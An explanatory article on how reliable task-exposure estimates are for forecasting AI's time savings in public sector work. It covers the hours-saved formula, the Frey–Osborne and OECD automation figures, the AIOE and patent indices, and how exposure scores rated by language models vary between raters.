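# How reliable task-exposure estimates are for forecasting AI's effect on public sector work

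## What a task-exposure estimate is and how it becomes hours saved

A task-exposure estimate is a calculation of how much working time artificial intelligence (AI) could save in a job, an organisation or a whole workforce. To make one, analysts break each job into tasks, such as reading a form or writing a letter, and judge which of them AI could do or greatly speed up. They then multiply the potential time saving per worker by the number of people who do the job. The approach spread after 2022, when large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) proved able to read, summarise and draft ordinary office documents. In the public sector, the result is usually published as a headline estimate, a single figure for the hours, posts or money that AI could save.

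In June 2025, for example, the Danish government and the associations of Danish municipalities and regions adopted the goal that AI should free at least 50 million hours across the public sector by 2035. *More time for what truly matters* (2025), from the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs, equates this to at least 30,000 full-time posts. That is about 1,670 hours a post, roughly one person's working year. A report for the Confederation of Danish Employers put the potential of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) far higher, at 84,000 to 96,000 posts by 2040, or 10–12% of the expected public workforce. Netcompany (2025), an IT company that sells an AI platform to public authorities, uses "roughly 100,000" posts in its marketing, apparently the top of the same range rounded up. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national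 institute for data science and AI, have published similar estimates. The Alan Turing Institute estimated that AI could support 41% of public sector working time.

Finance ministries want such figures because they plan budgets years ahead. The Danish site DK Havenergi reported from the launch of the country's AI strategy that a group of officials had been told to produce a target for posts freed towards 2030. The resulting goal runs to 2035, with "a significant part" due by 2030. In Britain, departmental plans already include savings from AI. HM Treasury's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* (2025) sets out almost £14 billion a year of efficiency gains by 2028–29, and many departments' plans include AI and digital tools. The sums it gives for AI by itself are small: £6 million a year from AI and automation in the Treasury, and £19 million at the energy department from staff using AI for everyday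 tasks. The Department for Work and Pensions, which administers social security, expects £177 million a year from digital improvements, including AI in benefit administration.

A shortfall would still be expensive because spending plans depend on the total. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute, calculated that if the government achieves only half of its planned productivity improvements, it would need another £9 billion in 2028–29 to keep services at the planned standard. Most of those improvements don't involve AI. The IFS considers AI's contribution potentially large but highly uncertain.

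Exposure estimates can have less influence on job cuts than people assume. In May 2026 the New Zealand government announced that it would cut about 8,700 public service jobs, or 14%, by mid-2029 (*New Zealand government announces plan to cut nearly 9,000 public service jobs*, Global Government Forum, 2026). The finance minister, Nicola Willis, named greater use of AI as part of the overhaul (*Public service to be overhauled*, New Zealand National Party, 2026). But the size of the cut was based on the public service's past share of the population, which had been 1% or less in 22 of the past 33 years. Interest.co.nz quotes Willis calling that "a good benchmark to aim for". AI was given as a reason to think that fewer people could do the work, an assumption that Allen, Boston and Macaulay consider far from certain in *The push for a smaller public service* (2026).

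### Exposure, adoption and cashable savings

Exposure is a judgement that AI could do a task, or make it much faster, at equal quality. The most widely used version comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 OpenAI-led paper by Eloundou and colleagues. Under its rule, a task counts as exposed if access to a language-model tool would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality of the output (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, *AI Exposure Scores*, 2026). A person or an AI model applies the rule to a written description of the task, without timing anyone doing it. The US think tank Equitable Growth therefore warns, in *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, that exposure scores "are not measurements; they are conjecture".

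An exposed task may be open to automation or to assistance. With automation, software completes the task without an employee, as when a program sorts incoming post by type of claim. With assistance, an employee still does the task but finishes it faster, for example by editing a draft letter instead of writing one. Many exposure scores don't distinguish between the two, but managers have to, because an assisted task still needs someone who knows the job.

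Adoption is the share of the relevant work that staff use the tool for. It is lower than the share of staff who have the tool. If 90% of caseworkers have an AI drafting program and use it for a third of their letters, the adoption rate for letters is 30%.

A cashable saving allows a budget to be cut. British official guidance calls such savings "cash releasing". HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2023) gives an example of a non-cash-releasing saving, in which ten staff answer 100 customer queries an hour and a better telephone system lets them answer 150. The improvement has a money value, but the department spends the same as before. The saving would have released cash if managers had kept output at 100 queries and reduced the budget, and the Treasury describes the difference as a matter of choice. The energy department's £19 million is non-cash-releasing because staff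 are to spend the time on other activities. The College of Policing's *Appendix* (2026) makes the same distinction for police forces, classing improved productivity as non-cash and lower labour costs as cash.

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. For a benefits system, that means deciding claims correctly and on time. Spare hours are an input that may add to this capacity.

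### O*NET, the source of most task lists

Most analysts take their list of tasks from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The department launched it in 1998 for career guidance, re-employment counselling, workforce development and personnel management, according to *A database for a changing economy*, a review of the system. The department did not create O*NET to forecast the effects of AI.

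O*NET holds data on 923 occupations. It describes their work in more than 19,000 tasks and groups these at three levels, with 41 general activities at the top, 325 intermediate ones below them and over 2,000 detailed ones at the bottom. Because the detailed activities recur across occupations, a rater can score one activity's exposure and apply the result to every occupation that includes it. O*NET also has nearly 277 descriptors of the work and the worker, such as skills and knowledge, by the US Department of Labor's count. The department collects data from workers, and updates come out every quarter.

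The database describes American jobs, so a forecaster elsewhere must first match national job titles to US ones. Lund and colleagues give two examples of the difficulty. Humlum and Vestergaard, studying chatbots in Danish firms, could include only occupations that matched cleanly between the two classifications. Serôdio, studying the British labour market, had to assume that certain American and British occupations were equivalent. Eloundou and colleagues raised a more basic worry about their own work, that a job may not be divisible into separate tasks at all. For example, an experienced caseworker knows which odd details in a claim deserve a phone call, and a task list may not include that knowledge.

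A task list also lacks something that every estimate of hours needs, namely how long people spend on each task.

### The calculation

Most headline estimates of hours are versions of one formula, whether or not their authors write it out:

**hours saved = N × H × Σ(t × e × s) × a × c**

N is the number of staff and H is the hours each works in a year. The sum, Σ, is over all tasks in the job. For each task, t is the time share (the fraction of paid hours spent on it), e is the exposure score, and s is the fraction of the task's time that AI saves when someone uses it. In the simplest schemes, e is 1 for an exposed task and 0 for any other. The adoption rate is a, and c is the fraction of the gross time saving that is left as a net saving after staff have checked and corrected the AI's work and dealt with any extra work it creates.

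Take an invented benefits office with 1,000 caseworkers, each of whom works 1,650 hours a year. Together they work 1,650,000 hours, divided as follows.

| Task | Time share | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading claims and evidence | 30% | 495,000 |
| Writing letters and notes | 25% | 412,500 |
| Calls and interviews | 25% | 412,500 |
| Deciding claims | 15% | 247,500 |
| Meetings | 5% | 82,500 |

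Suppose, again with invented values, that a rater judges only reading and writing to be exposed, and that AI halves the time both take. Exposed time is then 30% + 25% = 55% of the working year. AI saves half of that, 27.5%, or 453,750 hours, the equivalent of 275 full-time caseworkers. Many published figures stop at about this point. If staff use the tool for only 40% of their reading and writing, the saving falls to 181,500 hours, or 110 posts. If checking and correction then use up 30% of that saving, the office saves 127,050 hours, or 77 posts.

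The same office, AI and exposure scores can therefore yield 55%, 27.5%, 11% or 7.7%, depending on where the analyst stops multiplying. A journalist could report any of the last three as what "AI could save", but it would be careless to report 55% that way.

The terms differ a good deal in quality. Staff numbers and hours come from payroll records and are usually sound. Exposure comes from raters and has received much of the research effort. Time shares sometimes come from a survey, but analysts often assume them, for instance by giving every task equal weight. In the benefits office, equal weights would put exposure at two tasks out of five, or 40%, instead of 55%. The fraction of time saved is commonly assumed or taken from a trial in another workplace. Adoption, when included, is assumed, and estimates omit the allowance for checking more often than any other term.

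An analyst who omits a multiplier still assumes a value for it. Leaving out adoption in effect sets it to 100%, and leaving out checking amounts to assuming that the AI's work needs none. Checking can take more time than the AI saves, which makes c negative. For example, a caseworker who reads an AI summary of a medical report and then reads the whole report to be safe has lost time.

Because the terms multiply, modest errors in the same direction compound. If the time share of the exposed tasks, their exposure scores, the fraction of time saved, the adoption rate and the allowance for checking are each 20% too high, the estimate of hours saved is about two and a half times the true figure. Estimates can also be too low, because raters score the AI they know, and a score from 2023 may badly understate what a 2026 system can do.

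The formula applies a single adoption rate and a single allowance for checking to the whole job, although both vary by task. Staff may use AI for nearly every routine letter but almost never for evidence in a disputed claim. If the data are available, a more careful estimate would have separate values of a and c for each task, inside the sum.

The formula can also be used in reverse, since dividing a headline estimate by the size of the workforce gives the combined value of everything after N × H. The Danish employers' percentages imply a public workforce of somewhat over 800,000, so the official goal of 30,000 posts amounts to a little under 4% of working time, against 10–12% in the employers' report. The five years between the two target dates explain part of the gap. Another reason is probably that the official figure is a target politicians will have to answer for, while the employers'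 figure is an estimate of potential savings.

### Three questions behind one number

People often use a single headline estimate to answer three separate questions: what AI could do, what staff will do with it, and what the public will get. Lund and colleagues, drawing on a 2026 paper by Karger and colleagues, describe a similar habit in the wider debate on AI and the economy, where people discuss AI's capabilities, its economic effects and the right policy response "in a single breath".

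Exposure scores, and in part the fraction of time saved, measure what AI could do. An estimate based only on these describes a potential. A Treasury minister described the British government's figure of £45 billion a year from digitising the public sector in the same way, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). What staff will do with AI depends on adoption and checking, which in turn depend on training, rules, trust in the tool and how well it fits the office's other software. Raters can't learn about these factors from task descriptions.

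The formula does not measure what the public will get, because none of its terms counts claims decided or patients treated. Public service productivity does count them, since it is the amount of service delivered, adjusted for quality where possible, divided by the resources used. HM Treasury's appraisal guidance, *The Green Book* (2026), is broader still. It defines the social value of a proposal as all the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing, of which financial returns are only one part. Ministers tend to go straight from claims about hours saved to claims about better services. Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026) reports the deputy prime minister's claim that AI will save the Ministry of Justice "thousands of days" of staff time and also speed up justice and cut court delays. It may do both, but helping officials write up their notes faster will not bring forward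 a hearing that is waiting for a judge or a courtroom.

The Danish plan separates the questions more than most plans do. Alongside the 50 million hours, it has a target for use (at least 80% of government agencies using AI in their operations by 2030, where it adds value) and another for the public's experience (citizens and businesses finding it easier to deal with the state). Denmark could therefore hit one target and visibly miss another. The target for use is loose, though, because an agency with a single chatbot might count the same as one whose whole staff use AI every day.

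The benefits office could use the 127,050 hours to decide more claims, hold longer interviews with people whose cases are complicated, or reduce its payroll, and claimants would notice the difference. If most undecided claims are waiting for a doctor's report, faster reading and writing inside the office will hardly speed up decisions.

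## Scoring whole occupations

The easiest way to fill in the exposure term of the formula is to give each occupation one score based on its general traits, without scoring its individual tasks. An analyst then needs only the number of people in each occupation. The most famous result of this kind is that 47% of American jobs are at high risk from computers, and forecasters have since applied the underlying scores to public sector workforces.

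### How 70 labels became 47% of employment

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated which US jobs machine learning and mobile robots could take over. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 if the computer-controlled equipment of the day, given enough data, could do every task in the job, and 0 if it could not. They picked occupations whose labels they felt surest about. Tax examiners, paralegals and judges' law clerks were among the 37 that got a 1, and judges, nurses and economists were among the 33 that got a 0.

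That left 632 occupations without a label. To cover them, Frey and Osborne chose nine O*NET traits to represent skills that engineers still found hard to build into a machine. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented physical skill. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence.

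A statistical classifier then learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the traits went with the labels. For each occupation it calculates a value, f, which is higher the more the job's traits resemble those of the jobs labelled 1. It converts f into a probability:

**p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))**

An f of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and large positive values give probabilities close to 1. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 0.7 and low-risk if it was below 0.3, and counted the people employed in each group. High-risk occupations accounted for 47% of US employment in 2010, about 65 million of the 138 million jobs in the data. Medium-risk occupations accounted for 19% and low-risk ones for 33%.

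To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labels and had it predict the other half, repeating this with a hundred random splits. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Because the test compared its predictions with labels from the same group of people, the high score shows that the group judged consistently, but they could have been consistently wrong. The classifier also overrode some of the labels it had learned from. It gave waiters, who were labelled 0, a probability of 0.94, and surveyors, who were labelled 1, a probability of 0.38. Frey and Osborne counted such corrections as a strength, since any hand label might be mistaken, but they had labelled only the occupations they were surest about.

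The choice of traits matters a good deal for office work because none of the nine measures reading, writing or reasoning. Few office jobs need dexterity or involve cramped spaces, so an office worker's score depends mostly on creativity and dealing with people. General office clerks score 0.96 and supervisors of office staff score 0.014, although the two may spend much of the day on the same paperwork.

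Frey and Osborne's 47% referred to technical potential "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and they did not try to estimate how many jobs would be lost. Their probabilities also apply to whole jobs. A score of 0.7 for a caseworker means a 70% chance that machines could do all of the work, not that machines could do 70% of it. Such a score can't be used in the formula for hours saved, even though it looks as if it would fit.

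### Why workers' own reports gave 9%

The best-known reply came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, three economists at ZEW, a German research institute. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), they objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used the Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers in many countries report what they do at work.

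Arntz and colleagues first attached Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the American respondents. The survey recorded only broad groups of occupations, so each person received several candidate probabilities. They then fitted an equation that predicted the probability from the person's tasks and other characteristics, including education, pay, gender and firm size. They gave more weight to the candidates that were closer to the equation's predictions, fitted it again, and repeated this until the weights settled. They used the final equation to score each respondent individually, both in the United States and in 20 other countries.

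Only 9% of US workers scored 70% or more, the same as the average across the 21 countries. The share ranged from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

Comparing 9% directly with 47% exaggerates the effect of looking at individual workers. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), held everything else equal and found 38% of US jobs at high risk when scored by occupation, and 9% when scored by individual tasks. The drop from 47% to 38% must have another cause, probably the survey's broad occupational groups.

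Much of the remaining fall reflects real differences between people who share a title. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks score 98% in Frey and Osborne's list, yet Arntz and colleagues found that only 24% of them do neither group work nor work involving face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, who score 92%, the share is 4%. *No need for automation angst but automation policies* (Arnold, Arntz and colleagues, 2018) suggests that workers specialise in hard-to-automate niches within their occupation, which a description of the typical worker leaves out. However, the figures for clerks and salespeople don't show how much of the week the contact takes up, and software might still be able to do most of the job of a bookkeeper who meets colleagues for an hour a week.

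The number of jobs counted as high-risk also depends on the 70% cut-off. Suppose that 1,000 clerks share a title with a score of 0.72, so all of them count as high-risk. An analyst then scores them one by one, and 300 come out at 0.86 and 700 at 0.66. The average is still 0.72, but only 300 are now high-risk. A difference of a hundredth or two can also decide whether a whole occupation counts towards the headline figure, even though the estimates are rough. The American officials who interview applicants for government benefits score 0.70 in Frey and Osborne's list, which rounds to two decimals, so a reader can't tell which side of the cut-off they are on. Mail carriers, at 0.68, are clearly in the medium group.

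The statistical method probably also caused part of the fall. An equation that predicts scores imperfectly gives results closer to the average than the scores it was fitted to. Frey and Osborne's scores were clustered near 0 and 1, and the equation moved both clusters towards the middle. Some jobs that started at 0.9 will have fallen below 0.7 for this reason, whether or not the people in them do tasks that are hard to automate.

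Arntz and colleagues asked no engineers for new judgements and derived every score from the 70 Oxford labels, so their 9% is not an independent check on what machines can do. A later OECD study of 32 countries also built on Frey and Osborne's work and the Survey of Adult Skills. *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018), from the Canadian business council BCBC, reports that study's result as 14% of jobs having at least a 70% probability of automation. The same labels can therefore produce a headline figure of 47%, 38%, 14% or 9%, depending on the method and the countries covered.

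### Abilities and patents

Later indices moved away from estimating whether a machine could do the whole job. In *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) measured how closely AI is related to the abilities a job needs with their AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE). They take no position on whether AI would replace workers or help them.

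They started with ten applications of AI, among them image recognition, translation, language modelling and strategy games such as chess. O*NET describes every occupation by 52 abilities, such as oral expression, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. Paid online workers rated how related each application is to each ability, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding up the ten ratings gives an ability's exposure, A. An occupation's score is then the weighted average over its abilities:

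**AIOE = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)**

L is the prevalence of the ability in the occupation and I is its importance, both from O*NET. Suppose a job uses only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 6 and manual dexterity with an exposure of 2. If comprehension carries 80% of the weight, the job scores 5.2. If dexterity carries 80%, it scores 2.8.

Dividing by the total weight changes the rankings a lot. Surgeons need many abilities of every kind, so they ranked third in exposure on a simple sum, but they fell to 387th, slightly below average, after the division. Physicists, who rely on a narrower and mostly mental set, fell from fourth to 61st. Both versions are defensible. The simple sum measures how much of AI is relevant to a job, while the divided score measures what share of the job is exposed to it.

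Finally, Felten and colleagues rescaled the scores for 774 occupations so that the average is zero. The index therefore only ranks jobs relative to each other. Budget analysts rank fifth, but their score can't be used to tell whether AI would save them one hour a week or ten. The rescaling also hides progress, because the average would still be zero if AI became twice as capable at everything.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), Michael Webb scored occupations without human raters. He took verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. A task scores higher if its pairs are common in the patents, and an occupation's score is a weighted average over its tasks. The scores therefore depend on what inventors patent and how they word it, rather than on opinions about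 what AI can do. A technique that a company keeps secret, or publishes without a patent, has no effect on the score.

Researchers sometimes use several indices instead of choosing one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) used Felten's and Webb's scores and a third index that measures suitability for machine learning. They pointed out that each index rests on different assumptions about what AI can do.

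### How far the scores agree

Frey and Osborne's probabilities and the AIOE often point in opposite directions. The table compares them for some jobs that exist in government.

| Occupation | Probability that machines could do the whole job | Place in the AIOE |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement clerks | 0.98 | 7th |
| Budget analysts | 0.94 | 5th |
| Judges and magistrates | 0.40 | 6th |
| Financial examiners | 0.17 | 2nd |
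| Management analysts | 0.13 | 19th |
| University and college administrators | 0.01 | 11th |
| Groundskeeping workers | 0.95 | 11th from the bottom |

The two scores measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Frey and Osborne included robots, which is why groundskeepers score so high, and they counted only complete replacement. But a newspaper could describe both scores as the risk to jobs from AI, and a council that planned its training budget around one would neglect the workers the other ranks highest.

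The relationship between exposure and pay also reversed. Frey and Osborne found that computerisation mainly threatened low-paid workers with little education. A decade later, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, found that better-paid occupations were more exposed. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, compared a range of exposure measures and found that they converge in rating high-wage jobs as more exposed. The paper adds that it remains unclear whether exposure is good or bad for those workers.

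*Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compared three recent indices across 773 occupations. The AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) has a correlation of 0.86 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, who rated individual tasks and averaged the ratings for each occupation. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in exact step, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) Webb's patent score has a correlation of 0.03 with the AIOE and −0.03 with Eloundou's scores, so an analyst who replaced the AIOE with Webb's score would get an almost unrelated ranking of the same jobs.

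Agreement between the AIOE and Eloundou's score is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it appears, because they aren't independent. Both draw on O*NET, as Yu (2026) points out in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*. Rai concludes that the two scores largely measure the cognitive content of work and capture little that is specific to AI. An index of how much mental ability a job needs has a correlation of 0.85 with the AIOE and 0.70 with Eloundou's score, while the correlations for manual ability are −0.91 and −0.83. Pay data support this conclusion, since among jobs with similar cognitive content, the more exposed ones pay less. The familiar finding that AI exposure goes with high wages therefore mostly reflects the fact that mental work pays better.

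The ten applications behind the AIOE are also nearly interchangeable. Rai found that a single underlying factor accounts for about 88% of the variation in them. Similarly, when Felten and colleagues had earlier recalculated the index with language modelling as the only application, the new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones. The index hardly changes without image recognition, speech recognition and game-playing, so it can't be very sensitive to what a particular technology does.

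Even so, only four of the original 20 most exposed occupations were still in the top 20 for language modelling. Telemarketers now ranked first, followed mostly by university teachers. These top-20 lists, which newspapers like to print, are the least stable part of the index.

Rai's criticism has a limit, because language models do mental rather than manual work and a good exposure score should therefore rise with a job's cognitive content. Felten and colleagues say that cognitive abilities are the main driver of their score. The problem is that the scores add little once an analyst knows that a job is mental work. Webb's score has a correlation of only 0.13 with cognitive content, so the criticism doesn't apply to it, but Rai notes that nobody has tested whether it measures exposure to AI either.

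### Occupation scores in a civil service

This matters more for a ministry than for a whole economy. Jobs across an economy vary widely in how much cognitive work they involve, so an index that tracks cognitive content will separate actuaries from roofers. In a civil service made up mostly of desk jobs, nearly everyone does highly cognitive work. The organisation therefore gets a high average score, from which its managers learn little more than that their staff do desk work.

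The remaining differences in score between desk jobs may have little to do with AI. Felten and colleagues compare accountants and auditors with mathematical technicians. Cognitive abilities make up 80% of the requirements of both, yet accountants are at the 99th percentile of the AIOE and technicians at the 68th. The gap comes from the other 20%, which for accountants is almost entirely sensory abilities (seeing, hearing and speech) and for technicians is nearly half physical. That gap is a poor basis for deciding which finance team should try an AI drafting tool first.

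Occupation scores work better for coarse comparisons, such as between a council's planning department and its road crews. They also take little work to produce. Felten and colleagues explain how to score a firm by weighting each occupation by its share of the staff, and a government with occupational codes on its payroll could do the same for every agency in a few days. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, used the AIOE to sort American workers into more and less exposed groups while looking for early signs of upheaval in the job market. For that purpose, an error in any one occupation's score does little harm. Yu recommends occupational profiles of working conditions as a starting point for choosing contrasting places to study. A government could use exposure scores in much the same way, to decide where to send people to find out what staff actually do.

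Occupation scores are hard to apply to a title such as "administrative officer", which in the British civil service is a junior grade, not an occupation. People in this grade may process claims, answer telephones or keep a court's records. O*NET has no entry for it, so an analyst has to pick a substitute. In Frey and Osborne's list, general office clerks score 0.96, interviewers for government benefits 0.70, customer service representatives 0.55, and court, municipal and licence clerks 0.46. In a department with 10,000 administrative officers, scoring them as general office clerks instead of court clerks would move all 10,000 into the high-risk group. If the payroll records only the grade, the analyst has no good reason to choose one over the other.

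## Scoring individual tasks

A department that can't match its administrative officers to an occupation can still list their tasks. A rater scores each task and an analyst averages the scores, so two officers in the same grade get different averages if one answers telephones and the other processes claims. The average is the share of the work that AI could speed up, which the analyst can use in the formula for hours.

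### The rubric behind most task scores

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counts a task as exposed if using a model would cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the recipient of the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. A rubric based on this test sorts tasks into four classes. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could apply it easily, and set it fairly high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of their estimates.

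| Class | Condition |
|---|---|
| E0 | A language model saves little or no time, or lowers the quality |
| E1 | A chatbot by itself at least halves the time |
| E2 | A chatbot by itself doesn't halve the time, but extra software built on it could |
| E3 | The time halves only if the software can also handle images |

In their analyses they merge E3 into E2 and calculate three totals for each occupation:

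**α = E1**

**β = E1 + 0.5 × E2**

**ζ = E1 + E2**

"GPTs are GPTs" treats α as a lower bound, ζ as an upper bound and β as its main measure. The American results depend heavily on which total is used. By the human ratings, the share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed is 3% under α, which counts only E1, and up to 49% under ζ, which counts E2 in full. The often-quoted figure of 19% comes from β.

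The benefits office from the first section shows why. Suppose that a rater puts letters and meetings in E1, because a chatbot can draft the letters and write up the meetings. Reading claims and deciding them go in E2, because the AI would need access to the claim files and the benefit rules. Calls go in E0. (This rater is more generous than the one in the earlier example, who counted only reading and writing.)

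| Total | What counts | Exposed time |
|---|---|---|
| E1 alone | Letters 25%, meetings 5% | 30% |
| E1 plus half of E2 | The same, plus half of reading (15%) and half of deciding (7.5%) | 52.5% |
| E1 plus all of E2 | The same, plus all of reading (30%) and all of deciding (15%) | 75% |

The three rows describe the same office and the same ratings. Only the weight on E2 differs.

Eloundou and colleagues gave E2 tasks a weight of one half because somebody has to invest in the extra software before those tasks get any faster. The weight doesn't measure time saved, but it is easy to confuse with the halving of time that defines exposure. An analyst who reads 52.5% as time saved would calculate a saving of 866,250 hours a year for the office. If AI halves the time of the exposed tasks, the saving is 26.25%, or 433,125 hours, before allowing for adoption and checking.

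For a single office, 52.5% can't be the right figure for exposed time, because the office either has a program that reads claim files or doesn't. Exposed time is 30% with no new software, 60% with a program for reading, and 75% with programs for reading and deciding. A weight of a half makes more sense as an average across many workplaces. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) interpret it this way in *Nine Raters, One Index*, as a scenario in which roughly half of the feasible software comes into use in the near term.

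The scores also depend on the threshold for time saved. A tool that cuts a task's time by 40% adds nothing to any of the three totals, even if the task fills most of the week. Henseke and colleagues tried thresholds of 25% and 50% on British jobs, with otherwise identical instructions. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% at the lower threshold to 4% at the higher one, although the order of the jobs hardly changed.

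### Who did the rating

Eloundou and colleagues applied the original rubric to a large sample of tasks themselves. Contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models labelled most of the rest, and an early version of GPT-4 separately rated every task in the database.

The human raters mostly scored O*NET's general work activities without seeing which occupations each one belonged to. One activity, carrying out sales or other financial transactions, covers both casino cashiers and online merchants, though only the merchants do it entirely on a computer. The contractors also knew the AI better than the jobs. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good labels would need raters who do the work or know it in depth.

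People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 for 81% of tasks. Each put only about 15% of tasks in E1, so random labelling at that rate would produce about 75% agreement. The correlation between the two sets of E1 labels was 0.22. It rose to 0.65 for E1 and E2 together, which suggests that the raters broadly agreed on whether AI might help with a task but not on whether a chatbot would be enough.

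Both people and GPT-4 had trouble scoring some tasks that are common in government. These included meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits, and decisions and counselling, where a rule or norm calls for human judgement. If a rater moved deciding claims from E2 to E0 for this reason, the upper total for the benefits office would fall from 75% to 60%.

### Three newer models, three different answers

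Later researchers often use only GPT-4's ratings or get new ones from another model, as the Tony Blair Institute did for its public sector estimate. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) tested whether the choice of model matters by giving GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same rubric and tasks. The highest model's mean exposure was 3.6 times the lowest's, and agreement on the labels was as low as 57%.

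*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports the underlying figures as mean exposure of 0.14 to 0.51 and agreement of 57% to 73%. Accounts for general readers describe the exposure range inconsistently. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* presents 14% to 51% as the share of the average job's tasks, while IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin herself, presents it as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". The first reading fits the paper, in which mean exposure varies 3.6-fold, the ratio of 0.51 to 0.14. Northwestern University separately gives the share of high-risk occupations as 3% under one model and 51% under another, and the appearance of 51% in both pairs of figures has probably added to the confusion.

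Scores for single occupations can vary even more. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, economists are 10% exposed in GPT-4's ratings, just over 50% in GPT-5's and 80% in Claude's. Some of the rise since GPT-4 may be real, because AI can do more than in 2023 and the newer models were trained on text describing what it can do. But GPT-5, Claude and Gemini all date from 2025, so progress explains little of the differences between their ratings. Claude rated managers and supervisors, from chief executives to the factory floor, as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them very low. The two models seem to have used different interpretations of what it would mean for AI to manage people.

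Yin and colleagues then repeated the same employment study with each model's scores, comparing changes over time in more and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on the model. For counties, the estimates ranged from a statistically significant fall in employment to a rise that was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A researcher with only one set of scores could therefore have reported that AI was reducing employment or found no sign of it, depending on the model. IZA World of Labor describes the county-level rise as a prediction of employment gains, which overstates the result.

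### Stable rankings, unstable levels

Other comparisons of AI raters suggest much closer agreement, at least on rankings. Henseke and colleagues had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups, then weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was in their own jobs. Correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which used fourteen models to score Chinese job advertisements, reports a reliability of 0.81 for a single model's exposure scores, where 1 is perfect.

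Exposure levels were as unstable in the British study as in the American one. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on the model used. The cut-off exaggerates the differences, as Frey and Osborne's 70% line does. Mean exposure varied less, from 0.29 to 0.46.

Northwestern quotes Yin's finding that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other", which is harder to explain. The form of the question may be partly responsible. Eloundou's rubric allows only one label per task, whereas Henseke and colleagues let each model spread its probability over the four classes, so a mixed task could be 60% E1 and 40% E0. When they gave one of their models the original single-label rubric, its new ratings had a correlation of only 0.57 with its earlier ones, lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models. The wording of the rubric can therefore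 matter more than the choice of model.

The nine models rank tasks similarly, so a ministry can use any of them to choose which ten tasks to look at first. Estimates of hours saved depend more on the choice of model, because the formula multiplies by the level of exposure. If one model gives a mean exposure of 0.29 and another gives 0.46, the second estimate of hours will be almost 60% higher, all else equal.

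Averaging several models' scores reduces only the errors that the models don't share. Language models are trained on much of the same text, including articles about which jobs AI will affect, and Henseke and colleagues point out that comparing models can't show whether they all reflect the same mistaken opinion. Yin and her co-authors call the whole approach of scoring tasks with language models circular, because the technology under study also produces the scores.

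### Giving the rater evidence

One response is to give the model evidence before it answers. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. Without evidence, more than 20% of the task labels changed. When they supplied news reports and research abstracts about what AI could do, together with facts about the occupation, less than 1.6% changed.

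Labels can be consistent and still be wrong. Where the labels with and without evidence differed, human and AI judges preferred the ones with evidence in over 72% of cases. But the judges were choosing the more convincing of two answers, and nobody checked the labels by timing the tasks.

The same team then built a fuller index in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), using seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) to rate 18,796 tasks. For each task, a search program retrieved up to five relevant passages from about 53,000 news articles and research abstracts. The model received these passages and six facts about the occupation from O*NET, such as how often the work involves talking face to face. It had to split the task into two to five smaller steps, find the one that takes up most of the time, and label the whole task according to that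 step. A short written note at the end of a doctor's examination therefore can't make the whole examination count as exposed.

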